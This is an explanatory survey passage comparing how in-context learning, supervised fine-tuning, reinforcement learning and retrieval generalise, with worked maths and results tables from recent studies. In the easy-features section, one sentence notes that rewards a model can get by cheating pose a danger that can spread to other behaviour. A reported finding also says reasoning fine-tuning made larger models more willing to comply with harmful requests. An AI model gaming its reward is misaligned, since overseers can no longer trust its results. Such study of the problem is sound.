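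When learning in context from few examples, the model also tended to reuse individual values. If the prompt contained (20, 70), the model was likely to give that point's label to other points whose first number was 20 or whose second number was 70. This looks like exemplar-based generalisation, while comparing the numbers is a rule the model probably learned in pretraining, so the same prompt can bring out both tendencies.

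The order of the labels could override the numbers. When the labels in the prompt alternated between "Baz" and "Rud", ending with "Rud", the model answered "Baz" to every new query, even for points the prompt had labelled "Rud". It was continuing the alternating pattern instead of doing the task. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

Confavreux and colleagues then compared the activations for different inputs. For two lists of activations $u$ and $v$, they calculated

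$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After fine-tuning, the activations in the middle layers fell into two opposite groups, one for each label. Two points with the same label looked much alike there, even if their numbers were very different. With in-context learning, the activations continued to reflect differences between individual inputs, although those for points in the prompt resembled one another more than those for new points did.

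Confavreux and colleagues predict that this collapse would make fine-tuned models transfer less well to new tasks. If the middle layers keep little except the label, later layers have less information for answering a different question about the same numbers. They didn't test this prediction, and they found only a correlation between the collapse and the models' preferences. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, reduced the collapse but didn't remove it.

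Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B had similar preferences in context, although some learned the task less well than Llama 3 8B. The same preferences appeared, more weakly, when the researchers replaced the numbers with adjectives ordered from bad to good. The preferences are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model or to digits.

### Why the better method changes

These results are compatible because the tests ask for different things:

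| Study | Training data | Test | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lampinen and colleagues | Invented facts | Conclusions that follow from them | Usually context |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Strings from a grammar | New strings from the same grammar | Usually fine-tuning |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Strings from a grammar | Strings from a changed grammar | About equal |
| Confavreux and colleagues | Labelled pairs of numbers | The remaining pairs | Similar accuracy, different mistakes |

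Reversing a fact uses it in a way that training never required. If the fact is in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve either half from the other, and it has already learned during pretraining how to use such sentences. The advantage of context should shrink when the model is too small to use its context well, as it did with the smaller Gemini model.

Learning a language from strings is almost the reverse case. The test requires the same kind of next-token prediction as training, so fine-tuning directly improves what the test measures. The model may not have seen a similar pattern in pretraining, and a few dozen strings aren't enough to fully determine the grammar. Fine-tuning can keep improving over hundreds of strings and many epochs, while in-context learning has to infer the grammar in one pass through a fixed network.

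In the boundary task, the examples don't determine which side of the boundary many points fall on, so a learner has to rely on its preferences. Both methods start with preferences from pretraining, but fine-tuning can change the weights that hold them. This hurts when a preference is useful but helps when it is misleading. At 30°, for example, the preference for comparing the numbers is misleading.

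These results favour putting the shop's returns policy in the prompt, because refusing a return on day 31 follows from a written rule. If the shop has a thousand old replies and wants new ones in the same style, the results favour fine-tuning. The shop could also do both, as Bornschein and colleagues did.

The models in these studies are far behind the leading ones of 2026. Ghosh and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, Confavreux and colleagues went up to 27 billion, and Lampinen and colleagues used only Gemini 1.5. In some of these tests, which method did better depended on model size, so the results could change again with stronger models. The synthetic data prevent models from using answers learned in pretraining, but they also remove familiar words and background knowledge, which in-context learning seems to need more than fine-tuning does. In-context learning could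 therefore do better on real documents than these tests suggest.

The two methods can also use different amounts of computation on the same data. Suppose a developer has 1,024 strings of 50 tokens, or 51,200 tokens in total. Fine-tuning for 50 epochs processes 2.56 million tokens, and training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. In-context learning needs no training, but the model reads all 51,200 tokens for each question unless software saves the processed prompt. Without a saved prompt, the two methods have used about the same amount of computation after 150 questions. Augmentation adds to the computation for fine-tuning, because a model first has to write the inferences. A comparison that gave both methods the same computing budget could therefore favour either one, depending on how many questions the model has to answer.

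## Does reinforcement learning generalise differently from supervised fine-tuning?

In the comparisons with in-context learning, fine-tuning meant training on texts chosen in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own rollouts, so what it can already do affects what it can learn next.

### The two objectives

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the two losses side by side:

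$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x, y)\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes every answer in a fixed dataset more likely. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples answers from the current model (on-policy data). It weights each answer by its advantage $A$, which is positive if the answer did better than the model's other attempts and negative if it did worse.

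Most of the studies below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of answers. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much credit a token can earn once its probability has changed.

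If all four answers fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail every attempt in a group of eight about 92% of the time. So with GRPO, the model learns mostly from problems it currently solves some of the time. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of models that handle images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, as attributing part of reinforcement learning's advantage to this filtering.

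Another difference is that reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores for several correct answers at once, while supervised fine-tuning on one of them can lower the others. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, point out that "4" and "four" are both right answers to 2 + 2. Suppose a model has a separate score for each answer and gives "4" a probability of 40%, "four" 10% and "5" 50%. Supervised fine-tuning on "four" changes the three scores by −0.4, +0.9 and −0.5. Reinforcement learning changes each score, on average, by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. If either correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, the changes are +0.2, +0.05 and −0.25.

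| Answer | Before | After one supervised step | After one reinforcement step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| "four" | 10% | 30% | 11% |
| "5" | 50% | 37% | 40% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make the model more accurate by a similar amount. But supervised fine-tuning also teaches it to write the number as a word, while reinforcement learning mostly strengthens the correct answer that was already more common.

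### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values into 24 using arithmetic. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule.

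The researchers used Llama 3.2 Vision, with 11 billion parameters, and gave it some supervised fine-tuning first so that its answers had a stable format. They then continued from that point with each method separately. These are the results under the new rules, with navigation scored by the share of correct steps:

| Task | Start | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
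| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning also worked better when the task's appearance changed, for instance when the model trained on black suits and was then tested on red ones.

The collapse in navigation is the most striking result, but "memorizes" may not be the best word for it. The prompt contained the new rule, so the test partly measured whether the model still used its prompt after training. A model that needed only compass directions during training can get a perfect training score while ignoring the sentence that lists the permitted directions. Reinforcement learning avoided this damage in the card game, but it raised accuracy by only about three points, and the model still failed most of the time.

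### Longer training and better answers

In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that such failures often come from how researchers set up the supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long written solutions from a larger model, keeping only those that reached the right answer. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had gained little on some other subjects and had got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it was better than the original model on all of these, so stopping after one pass would have made the usual view look right.

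Early in training, the model's answers became very long and often included unproductive lines of reasoning. Later they became shorter and more accurate. The researchers call this pattern dip-and-recovery.

The choice of training answers mattered as much as the length of training. The next table compares the long reasoning with short human solutions to the same maths problems, which were of mixed quality, and with long reasoning about Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the one with cards:

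| Test | Before | Long maths reasoning | Short human solutions | Countdown reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME24) | 14.7% | 66.0% | 14.0% | 41.7% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 43.8% |
| Science (GPQA) | 44.1% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 53.0% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% | 52.8% | 61.3% |

The model improved at GPQA even though Countdown contains no science. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned general procedures, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. The improvement also depended on the base model. When trained on the long maths reasoning, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and it kept writing long answers without becoming more accurate. The same training also made larger models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

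Ren and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO using the same model, problems and number of updates, and supervised fine-tuning did better on all five maths and reasoning tests. They don't conclude that it is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. Supervised fine-tuning also had help from a larger model, while GRPO learned from the 14-billion-parameter model's own attempts.

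### As many answers as reinforcement learning gets

Another imbalance is that reinforcement learning usually uses several answers to each problem, while supervised fine-tuning often uses only one. To address this, Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 maths problems, with eight rollouts per problem for reinforcement learning, then averaged its scores on 12 tests of other subjects. The supervised answers came either from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with reinforcement learning.

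| Training | Number of answers | General average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | About 138,000 | 43.8 |
| Supervised, from Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| Supervised, from the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| Supervised, from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 36.7 |
| Supervised, from the RL-trained model | About 138,000 | 43.7 |
| Supervised, 90% RL-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | 44.4 |

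About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong, but including them still helped, perhaps because many contained useful steps. When the researchers repeated a smaller set of answers for the same total amount of training, the general scores fell. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that, for a fixed number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000. One possible explanation is that long reasoning from another model is harder to learn and needs more repetition than answers in a familiar style.

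These results are good evidence that the supervised objective doesn't prevent generalisation, but weaker evidence that developers can skip reinforcement learning, since the best supervised data came mostly from a model already trained with it. The lead of 44.4 over 43.8 is only about one standard error, and the researchers trained each model once. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it scored 42.6 against 42.5 for reinforcement learning.

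The gain from reinforcement learning in the general average is also uneven, with three of the 12 tests accounting for about four-fifths of it. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, most questions have ten options, so guessing would score around 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, and the one trained on a small set of Qwen3-14B answers scored 1.1%. Scores below chance suggest that the models often failed to answer in the format the test required. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning may therefore come from using the right format more often.

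### Why rare methods might help

Hou and colleagues propose that more answers help because they include more ways of solving a problem. For example, if 5% of a model's solutions to a problem use symmetry, there is a 34% chance that at least one of eight solutions will use it.

To test the idea, the researchers had a language model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, including parity arguments and proof by contradiction. A few methods were very common and many were rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used rare methods more often on other subjects. The researchers also trained a model on a dataset that left out solutions with rare methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times and got the answer right in 40 of those cases. A model trained on ordinary data used them 550 times and got the answer right in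 108. So training coverage affects which methods a model uses and how often they succeed, but it is less clear how much of the difference in overall accuracy this explains.

They also proved a related result for a one-layer transformer. Each question has $K$ correct solutions, each with its own cue in the prompt, and the test prompts contain only one of the cues. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy the frequencies of the solutions in its training data. If each solution needed in the test makes up at most $1/K$ of that data, the fine-tuned model's average probability of a right answer on the test is at most one half. Reinforcement learning rewards all $K$ solutions equally, and the model learns all of them.

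The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among the solutions and that the update averages over all possible answers. In the "4" and "four" example, the model started with a preference, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. With real rollouts, a method that the model never tries earns no reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore lose rare methods that a varied supervised dataset would keep.

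### Forgetting

A model can lose old abilities whether or not it generalises well from a new task, so forgetting has to be tested separately. Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost far more of its old abilities, especially after training on maths.

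They looked for a quantity that would predict the loss, and the best was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. It is zero if the two give every answer the same probability. In the example with 2 + 2, suppose two models end up 99% accurate. One gives "4" 79.2% and "four" 19.8%, which keeps their original ratio of four to one. The other gives "4" 1% and "four" 98%. Their divergences from the original are 1.61 and 3.20, so the second has moved about twice as far for the same accuracy.

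Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model, because it only reweights answers that the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues named this tendency RL's Razor. They found it without using the penalty that many developers add for moving away from the original model, so it doesn't require one.

The researchers examined the link between divergence and forgetting more closely in a small image network. They trained it to answer an even handwritten digit with any even digit, and an odd one with any odd digit, then measured how much worse it had become at recognising clothes. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends the divergence as a practical way to estimate forgetting,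 but it quotes the 96% figure from the image network.

Changing the supervised data provides the strongest evidence that the answers matter more than the algorithm. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully accurate set of labels that stayed closest to the original network. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting, much as it matched reinforcement learning's generalisation in the work by Hou and colleagues.

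Liang and colleagues offer a mechanism for how learning a different correct answer can make a model wrong about something else. They use a simple model that scores each possible reply with a weighted sum of the prompt's features. They split the change in these weights into semantics, which is the average change for all replies with the same meaning, and style, which is how each reply's change differs from that average. For any one prompt, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the semantics in the same direction. In the "4" and "four" example, the scores of the two correct replies rise by an average of 0.25 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.125 with reinforcement learning. The two methods differ much more in how they change the style.

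Suppose a teacher always writes "Yes" when the answer is yes, but switches between "No" and "Incorrect" when it is no. Supervised fine-tuning strengthens the link between "Yes" and whatever features the new prompts have in common. If an old prompt shares those features, "Yes" can become more likely than either negative reply even though the answer is no. Liang and colleagues proved that this causes errors on an old task that the model had mastered, even when every training answer is correct. Reinforcement learning causes no such errors if the model starts without preferring one wording of an answer over another. They tested the theory only in simulations of the simple model it describes, whose features stay fixed, so this is a possible but undemonstrated cause of forgetting in language models.

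If unfamiliar answers cause the damage, one remedy is to weaken their effect. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning as training towards a target that gives the next token in the data a probability of 100%. Some variants multiply each token's update by the probability the model already gives that token. For "four", which has a probability of 10%, the rise in the score would shrink from 0.9 to 0.09. This protects the model's existing behaviour, but a token may also have a low probability because the model lacks the knowledge it is supposed to learn. Xie and colleagues therefore take part of the target from a teacher model, which improved results in all ten combinations of model and dataset they tested.

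The other remedy is to rewrite the answers. In *Finetuning with Sampling*, Karan, Chen and Du (2026) gave a model an expert's full solution in its prompt and had it continue that solution in its own words from a random point. A sampling rule then favoured versions to which the model assigned a higher probability without the expert's solution in its prompt. After repeating this many times, they fine-tuned the model on the results. On chemistry, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 34.3% to 66.0%, compared with 61.8% when trained on the original expert solutions. Its average on older abilities fell from 59.7% to 58.6%, compared with 52.0% after training on the expert solutions. When the model was trained on rewritten answers to medical questions, that average still fell to 51.6%, so rewriting reduced forgetting but didn't always prevent it. Self-distillation, a related method, trains a model to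 imitate the predictions it makes with extra information in the prompt.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Reinforcement learning may not be able to teach a model anything new if it only reweights answers that the model already gives. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

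Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt has risen from 5.5% to 30%. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, coding and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models when $k$ was small, but fewer when it was large. The reasoning in their answers was already within the range of what the base models produced. Training on answers from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new patterns of reasoning.

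Hou and colleagues summarise several replies. One objection is that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, especially with hundreds of attempts. When researchers counted only attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning were correct, reinforcement learning did extend what the models could do. Another group trained for much longer and reported strategies that the base model could not reach. A third found that trained models could combine skills in new ways but remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of training problems can determine whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. This is plausible because practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on a hard one enough for GRPO to start getting a training signal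 from it.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking it can already produce any answer. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, it will succeed 37% of the time. The model could already do every step, but users would say it had learned to prove the theorem. The results of Yue and colleagues therefore don't set a firm limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve, particularly for models trained much longer than theirs.

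Expert solutions can help where reinforcement learning gets no signal. Karan and colleagues found chemistry problems that Olmo 3 7B never solved, even with the largest number of attempts they tried. After fine-tuning on rewritten expert solutions, the model solved some of these problems more than half the time. On maths, reinforcement learning after this kind of fine-tuning gave better results on the hardest problems than either method alone.

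### A shared preference for easy features

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also share a bias towards features that are easy to extract from a pretrained model's activations, even if those features predict the right answer less well. Earlier work had found this bias in supervised fine-tuning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found it in GPT-2 fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

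In one task, a film review began with a rating out of ten. The reward was higher for a positive continuation if the rating was above six, and for a negative one otherwise. In training, the word "review" appeared before every high rating and never before a low one, so the model could earn the reward by using either cue. Across several tasks of this kind, the easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the misleading one, the better the model did when the two conflicted.

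Examples in which the misleading feature appeared without the intended one could correct this. They had to make up 5% of the training data for the rating task, but 50% for a task that required counting spaces. Even then, in most tasks the models didn't reliably respond to the intended feature when it appeared alone. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and larger models may extract the intended features more easily. But the problem remains, because a reward only indicates whether an answer was good, not which feature the model should have used. Rewards that a model can get by cheating are a related danger, and the cheating can spread to other behaviour.

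### From one environment to another

A model has more chances to pick up such cues when reinforcement learning trains it as an agent that acts over many steps. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with three billion and seven billion parameters in five text environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world called BabyAI.

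Training transferred well between tasks in the same environment. When the larger model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often worked best, which fits the argument about curricula. Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The two models gained an average of 51 and 41 points in the environment where they had trained, but only 3.3 and 3.4 in the others.

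The average for the other environments combines large gains and losses. Training on the search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, apparently because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI cut the same score to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. As with the compass directions, a habit that always worked in training failed when the interface changed, but here the model had learned the habit through reinforcement learning. The study did not test supervised models for comparison, so supervised fine-tuning might have transferred even less.

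The agents forgot little when trained in a second environment. An agent trained first on shopping and then on the crafting game scored 86.3 on shopping, compared with 86.5 before the game training. It scored 82.5 on the game, slightly higher than an agent trained only on the game.

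## What does retrieval from a memory change?

When a developer trains a model on a text, the weights mainly keep what helped with the training task. A retrieval system keeps the text itself, so the text can help with a question that nobody expected. But the system first has to find the right text, and its search method has its own inductive bias.

Retrieval systems have two main designs. In one, stored examples help determine the probabilities for the next token. In the other, software inserts stored documents into the prompt. Some systems fine-tune the model on the documents they find, but that is a form of in-weights learning.

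### Letting stored examples vote

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced the nearest-neighbour language model. They ran a trained model once over a collection of text. At each position they saved the model's activations for the text so far, called the key, along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the system finds the saved keys closest to the current activations. Each of these neighbours votes for the token that followed it, and closer neighbours count for more:

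$$p_{\text{neighbours}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, f(x))}, \qquad p = \lambda\, p_{\text{neighbours}} + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the current activations, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and token of neighbour $i$, $d$ is the squared distance, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the vote.

Suppose there are two neighbours, one at distance 1 with token A and one at distance 2 with token B. Their votes are $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so A gets 0.73 of the total. If $\lambda$ is 0.25 and the model alone gives A a probability of 0.20, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.73 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.33.

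This improved predictions without any further training. On Wikipedia text, perplexity fell from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store held only text the model had already trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a value of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. For this small model, storing extra text also worked better than training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a store of three billion, reached 13.73, while the same type of model trained on all three billion tokens reached 15.17.

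Mixing limits how far the neighbours can correct the model, though. If the model gives a wrong token 90% and $\lambda$ is 0.25, that token still gets 67.5% even when every neighbour has the right one. A larger $\lambda$ gives the neighbours more influence, which helps when the model was trained on little text about the subject. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best on text like the training data, and 0.65 when a model trained on Wikipedia predicted text from books.

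### What counts as similar

The system generalises by treating some contexts as similar. "Dickens wrote" is a useful neighbour for "Dickens is the author of" because the same titles can follow both. A measure that counted shared words would rank "Austen is the author of" higher, and retrieving that context would make the wrong titles more likely.

Khandelwal and colleagues tested several ways of searching the same stored text. Taking the keys from one point in the model's final layer improved perplexity by 1.9, while taking them from the model's output improved it by 0.9. Replacing the neighbours with a predictor that matched the exact recent words improved it by 0.2. They also trained a model until it had memorised its training data completely, but mixing in its predictions improved perplexity by only 0.1. So the system needed a good way to find the relevant parts of the text as well as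 a memory of it.

Pretraining shapes that judgement as well. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that an ordinary language model also predicts by comparing its current activations with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. In this analysis, both halves of the mixture therefore depend on the same representation of the context. If pretraining has taught the model to represent topic more strongly than sentiment, retrieval will tend to find neighbours on the same topic.

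In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) asked which kind of similarity matters for grammar. They gave two GPT-2 models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned the higher probability. On relative clauses with rare words, retrieval from a store raised the larger model's accuracy from 41% to 70%. When the keys captured only the meanings of words, retrieval mostly didn't help and often lowered accuracy. For sentences with rare words, similar examples that lacked the right grammatical structure never helped more than random examples that had it.

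*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbours mainly improve predictions of common tokens and don't help with rare ones. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but the two studies measured different things. In a sentence with rare nouns, a model may still have to choose between "is" and "are", which are both common. Retrieval may therefore help a model deal with an unusual context without helping it produce an unusual word.

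Voting also works badly when an answer requires several facts. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested nearest-neighbour versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The store often helped a little with tasks such as classifying reviews, but it lowered most scores on questions that needed reasoning. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone answered Tesco, but a neighbour in which "Asda" followed "Supermarket giant" helped change the answer to Asda. Another question was which actor had starred in one television series and appeared as a guest in another. The neighbours supplied actors from the first series regardless of whether they had appeared in the second.

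Geng and colleagues then made sure that the right answer was always among the neighbours. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from different articles, the score for Llama 3 8B rose from 25 to 50, but many answers were still wrong. One reason is that the model receives only the neighbours' votes, not their text, so if two passages each contain half of an answer, the voting step can't combine them.

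### Putting documents in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets the model read what the search finds. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RAG as the default for companies whose systems must answer questions about documents the model never trained on.

A model that reads a passage can reverse a statement, combine it with another, or apply a rule to a new case. It also has all the biases of in-context learning. Suppose the shop's search finds eight old replies that all approve a return. The model may follow that pattern and approve the next return, even if the return breaks a policy in the same prompt. The answer therefore depends on biases both in what the search selects and in how the model generalises from it.

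### Latent learning

In experiments that began in the 1920s, psychologists let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore mazes. The rats ignored any food and water they passed. Later, when the rats were hungry and back in the maze, they went quickly to the food. They had learned where it was before they needed it, which psychologists call latent learning.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues argue that models rarely learn this way through their weights, and they treat the reversal curse as one example of this failure.

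To test the argument more widely, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on tasks in which the data contained everything needed for the test but never used some of it:

| Task | What training included | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| Codebooks | Complete definitions of codes, but no practice with some symbols | Encoding those symbols without seeing the definition |
| Reversals | 20,000 facts and 19,800 of their reversals | The other 200 reversals |
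| Mazes | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Finding the other five objects |

Each of the 4,096 codebooks replaced 40 input symbols with symbols from a larger set of 128. Some training documents gave a codebook's definition, some gave a message with its encoded version, and some gave both. After training, the transformer could recite a definition from memory. It could encode new messages if they used practised symbols, and could encode unpractised symbols if the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition, its accuracy on unpractised symbols was close to zero. Accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was also close to zero.

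The researchers then added a perfect retriever, or oracle. During both training and testing, it put at least one relevant training document into the context, usually among several irrelevant ones. The transformers did very well on the codebook and reversal tests. Supplying only irrelevant documents didn't help, and neither did training on larger batches, so the improvement came from the content of the retrieved documents.

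Even with this oracle, the transformers needed training data that taught them to use information in their context. One in eight documents in the reversal data stated a fact in both directions, which gave the model practice at reversing facts within its context. When the researchers removed these documents, accuracy on the missing reversals was about 12%, although the retriever still supplied the right fact every time. Without similar practice in the codebook data, accuracy was about 6%.

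The transformer, using only its weights, did much better on a fourth test, which used more natural text about a hierarchy of categories. If every other bird in the data has wings, a model can infer that eagles do too without having read it. When such associations were strong, the transformer handled even reversals fairly well. When the researchers weakened them, accuracy fell both with and without retrieval, and retrieval's advantage became clearer but stayed modest. The near-zero results therefore apply to facts that a model can't infer from the rest of the data, such as an arbitrary code.

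Lampinen and colleagues compare the retriever to episodic memory, which is memory for particular experiences. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the neocortex learns general patterns slowly. The usual explanation for having both is that slow learning keeps new lessons from disrupting old knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a stored experience can also serve a later purpose that didn't matter when it happened. Some studies found weaker latent learning after hippocampal damage, which supports this idea, but others found that rats with such damage were still capable of it.

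Augmenting the training data avoids a search later, but someone has to guess in advance which implications of the documents will matter. Retrieval doesn't require that guess because it happens after the question is asked.

### Agents that reuse their own experience

The maze experiments test the same idea in agents that have to act. The researchers trained one agent by reinforcement learning and another to imitate the best routes. Each agent saw only the area around it, and had often passed the five test objects on its way to something else. Retrieval helped both agents find these objects, but they were still much better at finding the objects they had been trained to find.

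The first agent's memories were activations saved during its own earlier episodes. They helped it only after certain kinds of training. In training, it had to visit five objects in turn in the same maze, so it could practise using what it had just seen. Agents trained with one goal per episode, or on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, failed the test even with retrieval. The imitating agent needed retrieved routes that began at or near its current position.

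These results show that an agent can reuse its own experience for a new goal when researchers choose which episodes it retrieves. Neither agent was a language model. A chatbot that keeps notes on its work would have to decide what to write down and later find the right note by itself.

### Finding the right document

For a simple reversal, a search for the name in the question would probably find the right sentence. Two-step questions are harder. To answer where the composer of an opera was born, a model may need one document that names the composer and another that gives the birthplace. The second document may never mention the opera, so a single search based on the question can easily miss it.

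Many systems search with embeddings. They turn each document into a vector in advance, turn the question into another vector, and return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner product with it. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on this method. Suppose that for every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$, some question should return exactly that set, with a gap of at least $2\gamma$ between the scores of the right and wrong documents. The vectors then need a length of at least

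$$d \geq \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

Each set of documents needs its own question vector, and these vectors must be some distance apart, so a space with few dimensions can hold only a limited number of them. With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, the vectors need at least 12 dimensions for pairs of documents, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. The longest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions. However, real users ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

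Weller and colleagues also built a simple test, LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each question asks who likes a particular thing, and two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. They also failed on a version with only 46 profiles, where vectors of 12 numbers would have been enough, so vector length can't be the whole explanation.

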